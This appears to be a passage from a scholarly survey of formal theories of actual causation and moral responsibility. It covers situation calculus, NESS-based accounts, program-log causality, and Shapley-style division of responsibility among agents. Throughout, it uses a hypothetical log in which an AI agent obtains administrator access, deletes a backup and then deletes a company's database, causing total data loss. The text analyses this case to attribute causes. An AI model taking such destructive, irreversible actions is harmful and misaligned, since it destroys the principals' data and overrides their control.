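A counterfactual test does not settle the status of step 1 either, because the one that Khan and Soutchanski proposed can be applied in two ways, with different results. Their formal definition collects the actions to remove link by link. Removing step 1 makes the restoration at step 2 impossible, and removing the restoration alone makes the deletion at step 4 impossible. With all three actions removed, the original backup remains, so the loss depends on step 1. The strike-out rule removes only steps 1 and 2, because the agent could still delete the original backup at step 4, and the data are lost anyway.

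In their car example, Khan and Soutchanski follow the strike-out rule and drop only steps 1 and 2 when testing the first attack. Their formal definition would also drop the patches at step 3, because the owner could not have patched the car if the recovery alone had been missing.

Which version is right depends on why the agent deleted the backup at step 4. If it did so only because it had restored that backup, the link-by-link version is right, and step 1 made a difference. If it would have deleted whatever backup it found, the strike-out rule is right. A log of actions and preconditions does not show which is true.

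The chain shows how this log reached its end, since every action in it supplied something that a later one used. That is a reason to include the restoration when reconstructing the route to the loss. But preventing the restoration would have saved nothing, so an investigator who wants to know what to prevent next time should look at steps 3, 4 and 6.

Whether the restoration counts as a cause also depends on how the deletion command handles a missing file. If the command reports an error, the chain includes steps 1 and 2. If it succeeds without doing anything, the deletion has no precondition, and the chain is steps 3, 4 and 6, as in the earlier search. I don't think the choice between two commands that have the same effect on an existing file should decide whether a repair helped to cause a loss. In their railway example, Batusov and Soutchanski leave out the engineer who flips the switch,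 because the train could take either track and still arrive. Deleting and restoring the backup also ends in the same state as leaving it alone, but the search follows both steps.

Facts from before the log began can also change which action caused the harm. In their 2019 paper, Khan and Soutchanski consider a car that drives to an intersection, turns, is hacked, which corrupts its collision-avoidance system, then drives on and turns again. Turning with a corrupted system damages the car. If the system was sound at the start, the second turn is the primary cause, and the hack and both drives are also in the causal chain. If the system was already corrupted, the first turn caused the damage and the hack contributed nothing. The log is the same in both cases, so an agent that doesn't know whether the system was corrupted at the start may know every action and still not know the cause.

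### Harms that do not last

Suppose an agent publishes a private file at noon and takes it down at one o'clock. At the end of the log, "the file is public" is false. Khan and Soutchanski's definition requires the effect to be true at that point, so it identifies no cause. But the file was public for an hour, and people may have read it.

The same device that worked for the recovered database works here. The modeller adds a fluent that stays true once it becomes true:

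HasBeenPublic(do(a, s)) ↔ a = publish or HasBeenPublic(s)

Publishing the file is the primary cause of "the file has been public", whatever happens afterwards. The modeller has to add this fluent explicitly, because an effect in these accounts describes a single situation and cannot refer to earlier ones. Khan and colleagues' 2026 paper also allows effects that mention which actions are possible or what would be true after an action, but these effects still cannot refer to earlier situations.

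Every temporary condition has a permanent counterpart of this kind, so the requirement that effects last does not prevent anyone from finding the cause of a temporary harm. This partly answers the objection, but which actions count as causes now depends on how the effect is worded. In the car log, if the effect is that some car has been hacked, the over-the-air attack at step 1 is the only cause, and the drive and the key-fob attack no longer count as causes. Khan and Soutchanski's finding that the first attack was not a cause holds only for the question of why a car is hacked now.

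The two wordings can also make different actions of the same kind the primary cause. Suppose the agent publishes the file again at two o'clock and leaves it up for a month. The second publication is the primary cause if the effect is that the file is public, but the first is the primary cause if the effect is that the file has been public. In the latter case the second publication is not a cause, even though it exposed the file for far longer. To capture the difference in exposure, the effect would have to specify how long the file was public, but Khan and Soutchanski's 2020 account orders actions without modelling how long anything lasts.

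A third wording of the harm is that a competitor has a copy. The competitor's download is the primary cause, and the publication that made it possible is an indirect cause. The competitor keeps the copy even if the file is later taken down. This wording is often closest to what the file's owner cares about, but the agent's log would probably not record the download.

I think rewording the effect doesn't answer the objection but only moves a moral decision into the description of the harm, though the choice of wording is not arbitrary. If the agent deletes a file and restores it before anybody needs it, the harm is completely undone, and it hardly matters that "the file has been missing" is true. But an agent that reveals a secret cannot undo the harm, because nobody can make a reader forget it. The right wording depends on what the people affected lost, which axioms about files don't specify.

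Halpern and Pearl defend the dependence of their results on the model, and a similar defence is good here if the investigator fixes the wording of the harm before examining the log. The parties can then argue openly about whether an hour of exposure counts as harm. If someone chooses the wording after seeing which actions each version makes a cause, the derivation is still valid, but the choice of wording has decided the result.

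### Actions that protect an effect

The causes so far all help to bring about an effect. In a 2017 symposium paper, Batusov and Soutchanski introduced maintenance causes, which are actions that keep an effect in place once it exists. Their 2019 slides set out the definitions. Tracing the causal chain backwards from the moment the effect became true for good cannot find these actions, because they may come after that moment.

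A threat is an action in the log that would make the effect false in some possible situation, even though in this log the effect was true before the action and stayed true to the end. The investigator regresses the effect through the threat to find the condition under which the effect survives. The action that made this condition true is the maintenance cause, and it always comes before the threat.

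In the slides' example, the effect is that at least two signals are high. The logged actions raise signals 1, 2 and 3 in that order, then lower signal 1. The effect becomes true when signal 2 goes up. Lowering signal 1 is a threat because it would end the effect if only signals 1 and 2 were high. The effect survives because raising signal 3 ensured that two other signals were high. Raising signal 3 is therefore a maintenance cause, although it did nothing to bring the effect about.

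Adding two steps to the server log produces a similar case. Suppose the hosting provider also keeps a copy of the data, and the effect in question is that the company's own systems hold none. At step 7 the agent deletes the provider's copy. At step 8 an engineer runs a recovery command, which rebuilds the database if the provider's copy exists and otherwise does nothing. Because the copy is gone, the company's systems still hold no data.

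The recovery command is the threat. Regressing the effect through it gives "not Backup and not Database, and the provider has no copy". Step 7 made the last part true by deleting the provider's copy, so it is a maintenance cause of the loss. The causal chain for the loss leaves out step 7 because the company's systems had been empty since step 6.

Khan and Soutchanski (2020) state a theorem that any action on which the effect counterfactually depends is in the causal chain. Step 7 is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Without it, the engineer's command would have recovered the data, so the loss at the end of the log depends on step 7, but step 7 is not in the chain. The paper deals only with causes that achieve an effect, and its theorem needs the further assumption that no later action would otherwise have reversed the effect.

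Batusov and Soutchanski combine the two kinds of cause. Starting from the effect, the investigator looks for the action that achieved it and any threats to it. Each of these leads to an earlier condition, which the investigator examines in the same way, until nothing new appears. Every action found this way is an actual cause.

The slides apply this to the one-bit storage circuit described earlier, which has eleven actions. The causal chain contains four actions that turned the bit on, and the combined definition adds others that helped to keep it on. The slides single out the lowering of the second enabling signal, which cut the circuit off from new data. The data signal then dropped and the clock ticked again, which would have turned the bit off if the circuit had still been enabled. Finding the lowering of the enabling signal takes two rounds, because the last tick threatens the bit and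 the drop in the data signal threatens the condition that protects the bit from that tick.

A repair can also be a maintenance cause. Suppose the agent deletes the backup, restores it, obtains access and deletes the database, and the log ends there. The company has had a copy of its data at every point. Deleting the database threatened this, but the data survived because the backup existed. The restoration is therefore a maintenance cause of the data's survival, and most people would give it that credit. But the combined definition also counts what made the restoration possible, so the agent's deletion of the backup is a cause of the data's survival too, which few people would accept.

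The definition counts only threats that appear in the log. If the engineer had never run the recovery command, deleting the provider's copy would not be a maintenance cause of anything, even though it would have made the loss just as hard to reverse. An investigator who cares about permanence would do better to define the effect as "nobody can recover the data". Step 7 is then its primary cause, whether or not anyone tried to recover the data.

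*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) objects to calling protective actions causes at all, arguing that doing so appears to conflate causality with responsibility. Once an investigator has listed an earlier protective action and a later action as causes of the same outcome, someone must still decide, as a matter of policy, whether the earlier one reduces or removes responsibility for the later one.

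The objection is strongest against the combined definition, which is based on the assumption that all the causes it finds are equally relevant to the original effect. In the eight-step log, deleting the provider's copy would then be as relevant as deleting the database, although deleting the database emptied the company's systems and deleting the copy ensured that they stayed empty. If different people had approved the two deletions, an investigator would need to distinguish these roles, and the definitions already provide separate names for them. Leaving out step 7 would be worse, because the engineer's recovery would have worked if that step had not happened.

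## Accounts built for machine ethics and program logs, 2015 to 2022

The worry about confusing causality with responsibility comes from machine ethics, where researchers write programs that apply moral rules to actions. A program cannot apply a rule against doing more harm than good unless it can work out which harms an action caused. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts* (Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues, 2022) describes two shortcuts in earlier programs, using the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. Some programs make the one person's death a direct, built-in effect of pulling the lever. Others compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to it. If a hitman shoots the person on the side track before the trolley arrives, these programs attribute the death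 to pulling the lever.

Security researchers have a similar problem when several programs interact and a breach follows, because some of the programs may have misbehaved without contributing to the breach.

### Steps that were enough for a breach

*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) uses the film *Flight* to distinguish breaking the rules from causing harm. In the film, a pilot drinks alcohol and takes cocaine before flying, and the plane goes into a dive because of a part that the maintenance staff should have replaced. A pilot might lose his licence for the drinking, but could go to prison for causing a fatal crash.

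The definition works in two stages. The investigator first finds the shortest beginning of the log that guarantees the violation in every run that starts this way. Only the order of steps within each program, and of messages between programs, matters here. The investigator then replaces some of these steps with dummies, which only return a value so that the program can continue. A cause is a smallest set of original steps that still produces the violation whatever values the dummies return. For example, suppose a program must never send the number 1, but it sets x to 1, y to 2 and z to 3 and then sends x. The first stage keeps all four steps, and the second keeps only setting x and sending it.

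Their main example is a password theft. A user receives an encryption key that supposedly belongs to a server, checks it with three notaries and accepts it if most of them confirm it. The key actually belongs to an attacker, but all three notaries confirm it. The user sends the password, and the attacker logs in. The user's program has to wait for all three replies, but two false ones are enough to mislead it. The definition therefore gives three separate causes, each with a different pair of notaries. The user is part of every cause despite following the rules, because the attacker needed the user to send the password.

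The server log gives a less welcome result, which Datta and colleagues did not work out. If the rule is that the company always has at least one copy of its data, the first stage keeps steps 1 to 6 and drops the wipe at step 7, so preemption is not a problem. In the second stage, steps 3, 4 and 6 are enough to break the rule, which matches the causal chain. But steps 1, 3 and 6 are also enough, because replacing the restoration at step 2 with a dummy leaves the first deletion in force. Step 1 is therefore part of a separate cause, even though the agent had reversed it.

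This describes the data loss poorly, since the deletion at step 1 had already been undone. It may still interest someone designing safeguards, because only the restoration kept the first deletion from being as dangerous as the second. The first stage stops at step 6, the completing action, but the second stage treats every step in a cause alike.

### Choices and automatic events

In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) distinguish automatic events, which happen as soon as their conditions hold, from choices, which also need somebody to make them. An event that supplies the conditions for an automatic event causes it, and one that supplies the conditions for a choice enables it. In their account, if John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John only enabled Pat's action. An event can also stop something from happening,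 by preventing an automatic event or excluding a choice.

Their choices include omissions, which are possible actions that an agent did not perform. The account would therefore include an operator who could have stopped the server agent after step 4 and did nothing, whereas the causal chain cannot. But the account also includes a very large number of omissions, one for every action that somebody could have taken and didn't, such as the Queen's failure to water the flowers if she had the chance.

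Berreby and colleagues then ask what happens to each causal link when people choose differently. One of their tests works like the strike-out rule and has the same problem with step 7. They leave preemption to future work. Another test asks whether a choice made the outcome unavoidable. A cook who lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can come in to turn it off, has made a fire unavoidable. If the cook instead expects the next baker to turn it off, the choice did not make a fire unavoidable, even if the baker fails to arrive and a fire starts.

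This test distinguishes the two deletions in the server log. After step 4 the agent could still restore the backup or leave the database alone, but after step 6 no action in the example can bring the data back. The loss of any way to recover the data is a better reason to treat the completing action as special than its position in the log. It also explains why the order of the deletions matters, since the last one ends every chance of recovery. If the hosting provider kept a copy, the data could still be recovered after step 6, and the test would no longer single out that step.

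Another test is whether the outcome would have been unavoidable without the choice. If a driver hits a pedestrian crossing a motorway, and another car would certainly have hit him otherwise, people tend not to hold the driver fully liable. But a gangster who commits a murder cannot excuse himself by saying that another member of the gang would have done it. The loss was unavoidable even without step 6 if a timer would have run the wipe at step 7 whatever anyone did. If the agent would have had to choose to run the wipe, the loss was avoidable, because the agent could have chosen not to.

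### Two factories and a lake

Sarmiento, Bourgne, Ganascia and colleagues keep the distinction between choices and automatic events and add a definition of causation that can handle preemption. They base it on Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Their language describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false at every moment. Events change the facts, and several events can happen at once.

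An event also has "actual effects", which are only the changes it made. Pressing a light switch when the light is already on is an event, but it doesn't turn the light on.

For a single fact l, an event e at time t is a direct cause of l being true at a later time u if three conditions hold:

- S(t) ⊭ l, so the fact was false when the event happened.
- S(t) ▷ {e} ⊨ l, so the event made it true.
- S(t′) ⊨ l for every t′ with t < t′ ≤ u, so it stayed true until the time in question.

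Here S(t) is the state at time t, and ▷ applies the event's effects to that state. If the harm consists of several facts joined by "and", the direct causes of each fact are direct causes of the harm. If it consists of alternatives joined by "or", the investigator collects the causes of every alternative that was true at time u. These sets of causes are the different sufficient sets in Wright's test.

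A direct cause may be an automatic event, such as a pipe discharging waste. The investigator then looks for the causes of whatever triggered it and works backwards until reaching an agent's choice or a fact from before the log began.

In the main example, a village gets its drinking water from a plant fed by a lake. One factory makes connected speakers, and its wastewater flows into the lake. Another makes life-saving medicines, and its wastewater is normally treated before discharge, but the treatment works have broken down. Automated agents decide when each factory starts production.

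| Event | When it happens | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Make speakers | the speaker factory's agent chooses to | there are jobs, and speaker wastewater |
| Make medicines | the medicine factory's agent chooses to | there are medicines, and medicine wastewater |
| Discharge | there is speaker wastewater, or there is medicine wastewater and the treatment works are broken | the lake is over the pollution limit |
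| Drinking-water fault | the lake is over the limit | the village has no water |

Suppose both factories start at the same time. The discharge put the lake over the limit, which caused the fault that left the village without water. Two conditions could each have triggered the discharge, and both held, so both production decisions are causes of the harm, as is the earlier breakdown of the treatment works. Under the but-for test, neither factory would be a cause, since either one's waste was enough to cause the harm.

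If the speaker factory starts first, its agent launches production at time 0, the wastewater reaches the lake at time 1, and the lake is over the limit from time 2. The medicine factory starts at time 1, and its waste reaches the lake at time 2. That discharge would have put a clean lake over the limit, but this lake is already over it. The discharge therefore has no actual effect on the fact that triggers the fault. Making medicines is a cause of a discharge, but no causal chain leads from that discharge to the village's loss of water, so only the speaker factory's decision is a cause of the loss. If the medicine factory had started first, only its decision would be a cause, however many patients needed its products. Sarmiento and colleagues want the value of the medicines to count only in the later moral judgement, not in the causal one.

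The result depends on the model recording only whether the lake is over the limit, even though the second discharge doubles the pollution in the story. If half of the pollution later drained away, the lake would still be over the limit only because of the medicine factory, but the model would still count the speaker factory as the only cause. To handle such cases, a modeller has to record how polluted the lake is. Batusov and Soutchanski's maintenance causes address a similar problem.

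This account departs most clearly from the causal chain in its treatment of "or". Sarmiento and colleagues describe a person strapped to electrodes in a circuit with three switches side by side. Current flows if the power is on and at least one switch is closed. Switch 1 starts closed. Somebody opens it while somebody else closes switch 2, and then two more people close switch 3 and turn on the power. By their definition, the causes of the shock are closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power.

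They argue that Batusov and Soutchanski's account would instead trace the shock to the initial closing of switch 1, which was open when the current flowed. Batusov and Soutchanski's logic allows only one action at a time, so it has to put the opening of switch 1 and the closing of switch 2 in some order. If switch 2 closed just before switch 1 opened, the argument is right, because "some switch is closed" was true throughout and the backward search finds nothing in the log that made it true. If switch 1 opened first, the search finds the closing of switch 2.

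Sarmiento and colleagues also considered giving switch 2 priority over switch 3 because switch 2 closed earlier, but decided that such priority is a matter of responsibility rather than causation. By the same reasoning, both erasure marks in the earlier example are causes, although the causal chain contained only the first.

Sarmiento and colleagues also turned the definition into a program using answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that fit them. One rule creates a causal link when an event changes a fact. Another extends the link for as long as the fact stays true, so the link ends if the change is reversed. These rules are the same for every problem, and the user supplies only the events, the starting facts and the actions taken. Sarmiento and colleagues proved that the program finds exactly the causes that meet the definition,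 provided the user writes the effect as a list of alternatives without redundant or contradictory parts.

### Effects that come and go

Khan and Soutchanski require an effect to last to the end of the log. *Explaining Actual Causation via Reasoning About Actions and Change* (LeBlanc, 2018) drops this requirement. Any event that turns the outcome from false to true is a transition event, and one log can contain several. In the log of the hacked car, both the over-the-air attack at step 1 and the key-fob attack at step 5 are transition events. If an engineer recovers the company's data after step 6 of the server log, step 6 is still a transition event for the loss.

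LeBlanc also gives the other contributing events separate names. If Suzy loads a gun and shoots a turkey, the shot is the transition event and loading the gun supported it, unless the gun was loaded from the start. On the server log, step 6 is the transition event. Step 4 is an "outcome supporting event" because it contributed the part of the loss that step 6 did not, and step 3 is a "transition supporting event" because it made step 6 possible. Step 1 is not a supporting event, because a supporting event has to be the most recent one to make its condition true. The shorter causal chain contains the same three steps, but LeBlanc's framework gives the completing action its own role. LeBlanc (2019), a dissertation with the same title, reported a program for the framework, also in answer set programming.

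In the account by Sarmiento and colleagues, an investigator asks what caused a fact to hold at a particular moment. If an agent publishes a file at noon and removes it at one o'clock, the agent caused the file to be public at half past twelve. At two o'clock the file is not public, so there is no public exposure to explain. Specifying the moment has the same effect as cutting the log short, and the investigator doesn't need a new condition for each temporary harm, but someone must still decide which moment matters.

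For Datta and colleagues, a violation cannot be undone at all. They prove that every violation has a cause only for rules that stay broken once broken, such as "nobody but the owner ever has access to the account". Taking away the attacker's access afterwards does not repair the breach. (The rule must also not depend on the order of unrelated steps in different programs.)

The rules in Berreby and colleagues' paper count an event as a cause if it made a condition true and that condition was true when the automatic event happened, but they don't require the condition to have stayed true in between. If "total data loss" is an automatic event that happens when both copies are missing, step 1 is a cause of it, because the backup was missing after step 1 and missing again at the end. Their strike-out test would flag the link from step 1 as weak, since the loss happens without that step, but with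 the wipe at step 7 it would also flag the link from step 6. Sarmiento and colleagues' third condition closes this gap in the rules.

### The server log without its preconditions

Under Sarmiento and colleagues' definition, the loss consists of two facts, that the backup is missing and that the database is missing. Step 1 made the first fact true, but step 2 made it false again, so step 1 fails the third condition. Step 4 made the first fact true for the rest of the log, and step 6 did the same for the second. The wipe at step 7 has no actual effect, because both facts were already true. Steps 4 and 6 are therefore the causes, with equal status. Both deletions would still be causes if their order were reversed.

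The causal chain had the same two steps plus step 3, obtaining administrator access. When the model also required a backup to exist before the agent could delete it, the chain grew to include the first deletion and the restoration. Sarmiento and colleagues' answer is the same with or without that requirement. The search stops at choices, and step 4 was the agent's choice, so the steps that made it possible only enabled it. This removes the odd result that restoring a backup helped cause the data loss.

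Step 3 is left out for the same reason, which is harder to accept because the agent could not have deleted the database without access, and an investigator would want to know how it got that access. Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate enabling with a person who forgets to close a door and a burglar who then robs the house. Berreby and colleagues justify the distinction by saying that people cannot be fully causally responsible for the choices of others. Neither the example nor the justification applies when the same agent obtains the access and uses it.

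The answer also depends on which events count as choices. Sarmiento and colleagues treat the decisions of automated factory agents as choices, so the steps of an AI agent presumably qualify too. But suppose a script, not the agent, carried out step 4, and the script deletes every new backup as soon as it appears. The deletion is then an automatic event triggered by the restoration, so the restoration is again a cause of the loss. Many real logs mix the two kinds of step, and an entry that reads only "backup deleted" may not show which kind it was.

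Berreby and colleagues point out that legal philosophers disagree about enabling. Moore, and Hart and Honoré, deny that someone who merely enables another person's wrongdoing causes the resulting harm, while John Gardner counts complicity as a cause. Their program can express Gardner's view with one extra rule: whatever enables a choice also causes what the choice causes. Adding the same rule to Sarmiento and colleagues' definition for a single agent's steps would make step 3 count as a cause again. Steps 1 and 2 would also count if deleting a backup requires one to exist, and the result would be the causal chain again. Neither version of the definition counts only steps 3, 4 and 6 as causes, although removing any of those steps would have saved the data.

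## From causing a harm to being responsible for it, 2021 to 2025

Deleting the backup at step 4 of the server log is a cause of the data loss under nearly every account so far, but that alone does not make the agent responsible for the loss. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives the example of a train that hits a car crossing the line illegally, killing the car's driver. The train's driver is not responsible for the death, because he could not have known that the car would be there. Philosophers therefore usually require two conditions for responsibility in addition to causation. The epistemic condition concerns what the agent knew or could have foreseen, and the control condition requires the right kind of control over the action.

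### What an agent can find out about causes

In Khan and Soutchanski's example, a car's collision-avoidance system may already have been corrupted at the start, so an agent can know every action in the log and still not know the cause. *Knowing Why* (2021) studies how such an agent could find out. Khan and Lespérance represent the agent's knowledge by the set of situations it cannot rule out, and it knows whatever is true in all of them. They also make "this action caused that effect" a statement within the logic, so an agent can know, doubt or learn it.

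In one example, a robot holding a block drops it, quenches it (cools it suddenly, which makes it brittle), quenches a second block, then picks the first block up and drops it again. At the end, the first block is broken. If it was sturdy at the start, the second drop broke it, and the causal chain contains both drops, the quenching of the first block and the picking up. The first drop is in the chain because the robot needed an empty gripper to pick the block up. If the block was fragile from the start, the first drop broke it and is the only cause.

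A robot that doesn't know which of these is true can still be sure that the first drop was a cause and that quenching the second block was not, but it cannot tell whether the other three actions were causes. If it also knows that the fragile blocks at the start were exactly those made of glass, it can check afterwards whether the broken block is glass and so learn which actions were causes. Khan and Lespérance prove that one check of this kind is enough whenever all situations consistent with its result have the same causes.

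Gaining knowledge can be a cause of a physical effect. A thief goes to a bank, waits in the queue, watches a customer enter a PIN, leaves the queue, steals the customer's card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. The causes of the thief getting the money are going to the bank, watching the PIN, stealing the card and making the withdrawal. Watching changed only what the thief knew, but the withdrawal was impossible without the PIN. Similarly, if the server agent obtained administrator access at step 3 with a password from a configuration file, reading that file would be a cause of the data loss. A log that records only changes to the server would not include this step.

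Khan and Lespérance assume that the agent sees every action and that whatever it knows is true, and they leave responsibility to future work. Knowledge that an agent gains after a loss also cannot show that it foresaw the loss.

### A causal and an epistemic condition

In Beckers's general scheme, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else. For AI systems, Beckers leaves free will aside and treats any action that results from the correct operation of the system's program as under the system's control.

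The epistemic condition is circular as stated because it mentions responsibility, so each account has to replace it with a more definite condition. Beckers compares his version with those of two earlier pairs of researchers. All three versions represent the agent's beliefs as probabilities it held before acting.

| Account | Test for causation | The agent is responsible only if another action had |
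|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees (2012) | NESS test, for direct causes only | a lower probability of causing the outcome |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) | Halpern's 2015 definition | a lower probability of the outcome |
| Beckers | NESS test with a counterfactual condition | a lower probability of the outcome, or an equal one and a lower probability of causing it |

(Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did not define responsibility explicitly. Beckers assembled this version from their definitions of related ideas.)

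Two cases show why Beckers combines the earlier conditions. In one, a bomb goes off if either of two switches is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will turn on switch 1. The assassin turns on switch 2, the colleague does nothing, and the bomb goes off. The assassin is clearly responsible, since he raised the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. But turning on switch 2 had only a 40% chance of causing the explosion, because it would be a cause only if switch 1 stayed off. Leaving switch 2 off had a 60% chance of causing it, because if the colleague turned on switch 1, having switch 2 off would let an extra detonator work. By Braham and van Hees's condition, the assassin is not responsible, because he chose the action less likely to cause the explosion.

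In the other case, ten reliable marksmen fire at a prisoner, each certain that the others will fire. No marksman can change the probability of death, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition none is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable, because each could have made sure he was not one of the killers.

Beckers therefore puts the outcome first and uses causation to break ties. Let Pr(O | a) be the probability, in the agent's view, that outcome O happens if it does a. An agent that does a is responsible for O if a causes O and there is some alternative action a′ such that either:

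1. Pr(O | a) > Pr(O | a′), or
2. Pr(O | a) = Pr(O | a′) and Pr(a causes O) > Pr(a′ causes O).

Beckers's test for causation starts from the NESS test, under which a direct cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Beckers counts a set as sufficient only if it guarantees the result whatever values the model's other variables take. Chains of direct causes connect an action to more distant results. This alone would count some omissions as causes. If the faster of two assassins decides not to shoot and the slower one's bullet hits the victim, a chain runs from the decision not to shoot to the death. Beckers therefore also requires that the action have at least one alternative that would not lead to the result along the same chain or part of it, which rules out the faster assassin's decision as a cause.

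Beckers rejects Halpern's 2015 definition because of a variant of the loaded-gun case. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner, but in this variant C shoots only because B did not. The prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had tried to fire it, so under Halpern's definition A's loading is part of a cause of the death. Beckers objects that loading the gun contributed nothing, because nobody fired it.

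### Step 4 with and without foresight

Under the structural equations given earlier, step 4 of the server log meets Beckers's causal condition. The missing backup and the missing database together guarantee the data loss, but neither is enough by itself. Step 4 is the reason the backup was missing, and if the agent had left the backup alone, the data would have survived.

For the epistemic condition, let p be the probability the agent assigns, just before step 4, to somebody later deleting the database. The probability of total loss is then p if the agent deletes the backup and 0 if it doesn't. So the agent is responsible for the loss through step 4 if p is greater than 0.

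An agent that already intends to delete the database has a p close to 1 and is responsible. An agent that is tidying up old files, and rules out any threat to the database, has a p of 0. Its deletion still caused the loss, but it is not responsible for the loss through that step. An agent that sees a one-in-a-million chance of the database disappearing is also responsible, just like the one that plans to delete it. Beckers distinguishes these two agents by adding a degree of responsibility, which is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus a weight α times any increase in the probability of causing it. For step 4 this is (1 + α)p, which is tiny for the agent that saw a one-in-a-million risk. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for step 4 is 1 whatever the agent believed.

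A person can estimate the chance that a disk will fail, but the later deletion is the agent's own choice, and it is less clear what probability an agent should give to something it has not yet decided to do. If the agent decided to delete the database only at step 5, p could have been very small at step 4. The log would contain the same six actions if the agent had decided earlier, so an investigator would need some record of the agent's plans.

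An agent can even cause a loss through two actions and be responsible for neither. Suppose it saw no threat to the database when it deleted the backup at step 4, and by step 6 it has forgotten this and believes the backup still exists. It then deletes the database, believing there is no risk of total loss. A person would probably be blamed for forgetting, but Beckers's definition uses the beliefs the agent had, not those it should have had.

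Suppose that before step 6 the agent is certain that a timer will wipe the disk at step 7 whatever it does. Deleting the database then doesn't change the probability of loss, so the agent is not responsible under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition. It is still responsible under Beckers's second clause, because it could have left the destruction to the timer.

### Agents that act at the same moment

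So far the log has recorded one action at a time, but a company may run several agents at once. In *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2025) have every agent make a move at each tick of a clock, without knowing the others' choices. The joint action tick(m₁, …, mₙ) contains one move for each of the n agents, and its effects depend on the combination of moves.

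In their version of the bottle example, Suzy's stones are small, so she needs two hits to break the bottle, while Billy's stone is large enough to break it with one.

| Tick | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | picks up her stones | something irrelevant |
| 1 | throws | picks up his stone |
| 2 | something irrelevant | something irrelevant |
| 3 | throws | throws |

The bottle breaks at tick 3. The usual backward search identifies the joint actions at ticks 0, 1 and 3 as causes, including Billy's irrelevant move at tick 0. Karimian and colleagues therefore look inside each joint action for the smallest sets of moves that would have been enough. They replace the other moves with "wait", which has no effect, and check that the bottle still breaks and stays broken. At tick 3 either throw is enough, so the search splits in two. In one chain Suzy picks up her stones and throws twice, and in the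 other Billy picks up his stone and throws it.

No chain contains both final throws, since one of them would be unnecessary. Halpern's 2015 definition instead treats such a pair as the cause. The treatment of preemption is unchanged. If Billy throws one tick after Suzy has broken the bottle, his throw is in no chain.

This also removes an oddity in how the causal chain treated the two erasure marks, where only the earlier mark was a cause. If two agents mark the disk at the same tick, there are two chains, each containing one mark. But if one agent acts a tick sooner, the later mark is again left out.

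### Ensuring, preventing and contributing

Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, a master's thesis that includes joint work with Khan and Lespérance, uses these chains to define responsibility for groups of agents, including groups of one. A strategy fixes what an agent does in every situation. The main definitions are:

- Active strategic responsibility: the group's strategy guarantees the outcome whatever everyone else does, and no smaller group within it could guarantee the outcome. The group also had another strategy that would have avoided the outcome for at least some choices by the others.
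- Passive strategic responsibility: the outcome happened, and at some earlier point the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, given what the others were going to do.
- Causal responsibility: every member of the group contributed a real move, not a "wait", to the same complete causal chain.
- Combined responsibility: the group has both causal and passive strategic responsibility.

Karimian does not apply these to the bottle, but the answers follow if Suzy and Billy would each have thrown whatever the other did:

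| Group | Active | Passive | Causal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy | yes | no | yes | no |
| Billy | yes | no | yes | no |
| Suzy and Billy together | no | yes | no | no |

Each child alone guaranteed that the bottle would break, and neither alone could have saved it. They could have saved it together, but no single chain contains moves by both. Nobody therefore has combined responsibility for the broken bottle, even though both children broke it deliberately. Combined responsibility fails in this ordinary case of overdetermination, although it seems the strictest and most reliable of these notions.

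Karimian's example is an attempted murder in which two killers each put half of a lethal dose into a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, the second killer would have done so a moment later.

| Group | Causal | Passive | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
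| The guard | no | yes | no |

Nobody in the table has active responsibility. The killers did not guarantee the outcome, for instance, because the guard could have stopped them.

The guard resembles the operator who failed to stop the agent after step 4 and does not appear in the causal chain. Doing nothing is a choice within a strategy, so both have passive responsibility.

The result for the waiter is less secure. Karimian describes her as an innocent bystander, but the definitions clear her only because the second killer was ready to serve the drink. Without that plan, she could have prevented the attempt by not serving, and she would bear combined responsibility even though she knew nothing about the poison. The passive notion holds everyone else's strategy fixed and asks whether a change by one group would have made a difference. This is the but-for test applied to strategies, so a backup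 plan excuses the waiter just as the wipe at step 7 excused step 6. Karimian acknowledges that the account leaves out knowledge and intentions, which a full theory would need. The account also does not divide responsibility among the members of a group.

### Dividing responsibility among players

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) covers what each agent knows and assigns each a share of the responsibility. It describes a case as a game tree, in which each branch is a possible choice. A player who cannot tell certain points in the tree apart must make the same choice at all of them.

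A group has forward responsibility for a harm if it could rule the harm out from the start and no smaller group within it could. After the harm, a group has strategic backward responsibility if, at some point along the actual path, it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, given what it knew then. Causal backward responsibility does not depend on what the group knew, and it holds the other players' strategies fixed. Baier and colleagues prove that causal backward responsibility coincides with the but-for test when they translate a causal model into a game.

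Responsibility is divided by the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing gains among cooperating players. If the players join a group one at a time, a player's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which that player's arrival makes the group responsible.

In one example, three accident victims need help and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first and third help, the second and fourth do not, and a victim dies. The fourth bystander has all the strategic responsibility, because only she knew that her choice would decide whether the last victim lived. The second bystander could still hope that the others would help.

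In another scenario, only the first bystander helps, and the fourth would have helped if the third had. The causal shares are 2/3 for the third bystander, 1/6 each for the second and fourth, and 0 for the first. The third bears most of the responsibility because helping would have saved two people, one directly and one by leading the fourth to help.

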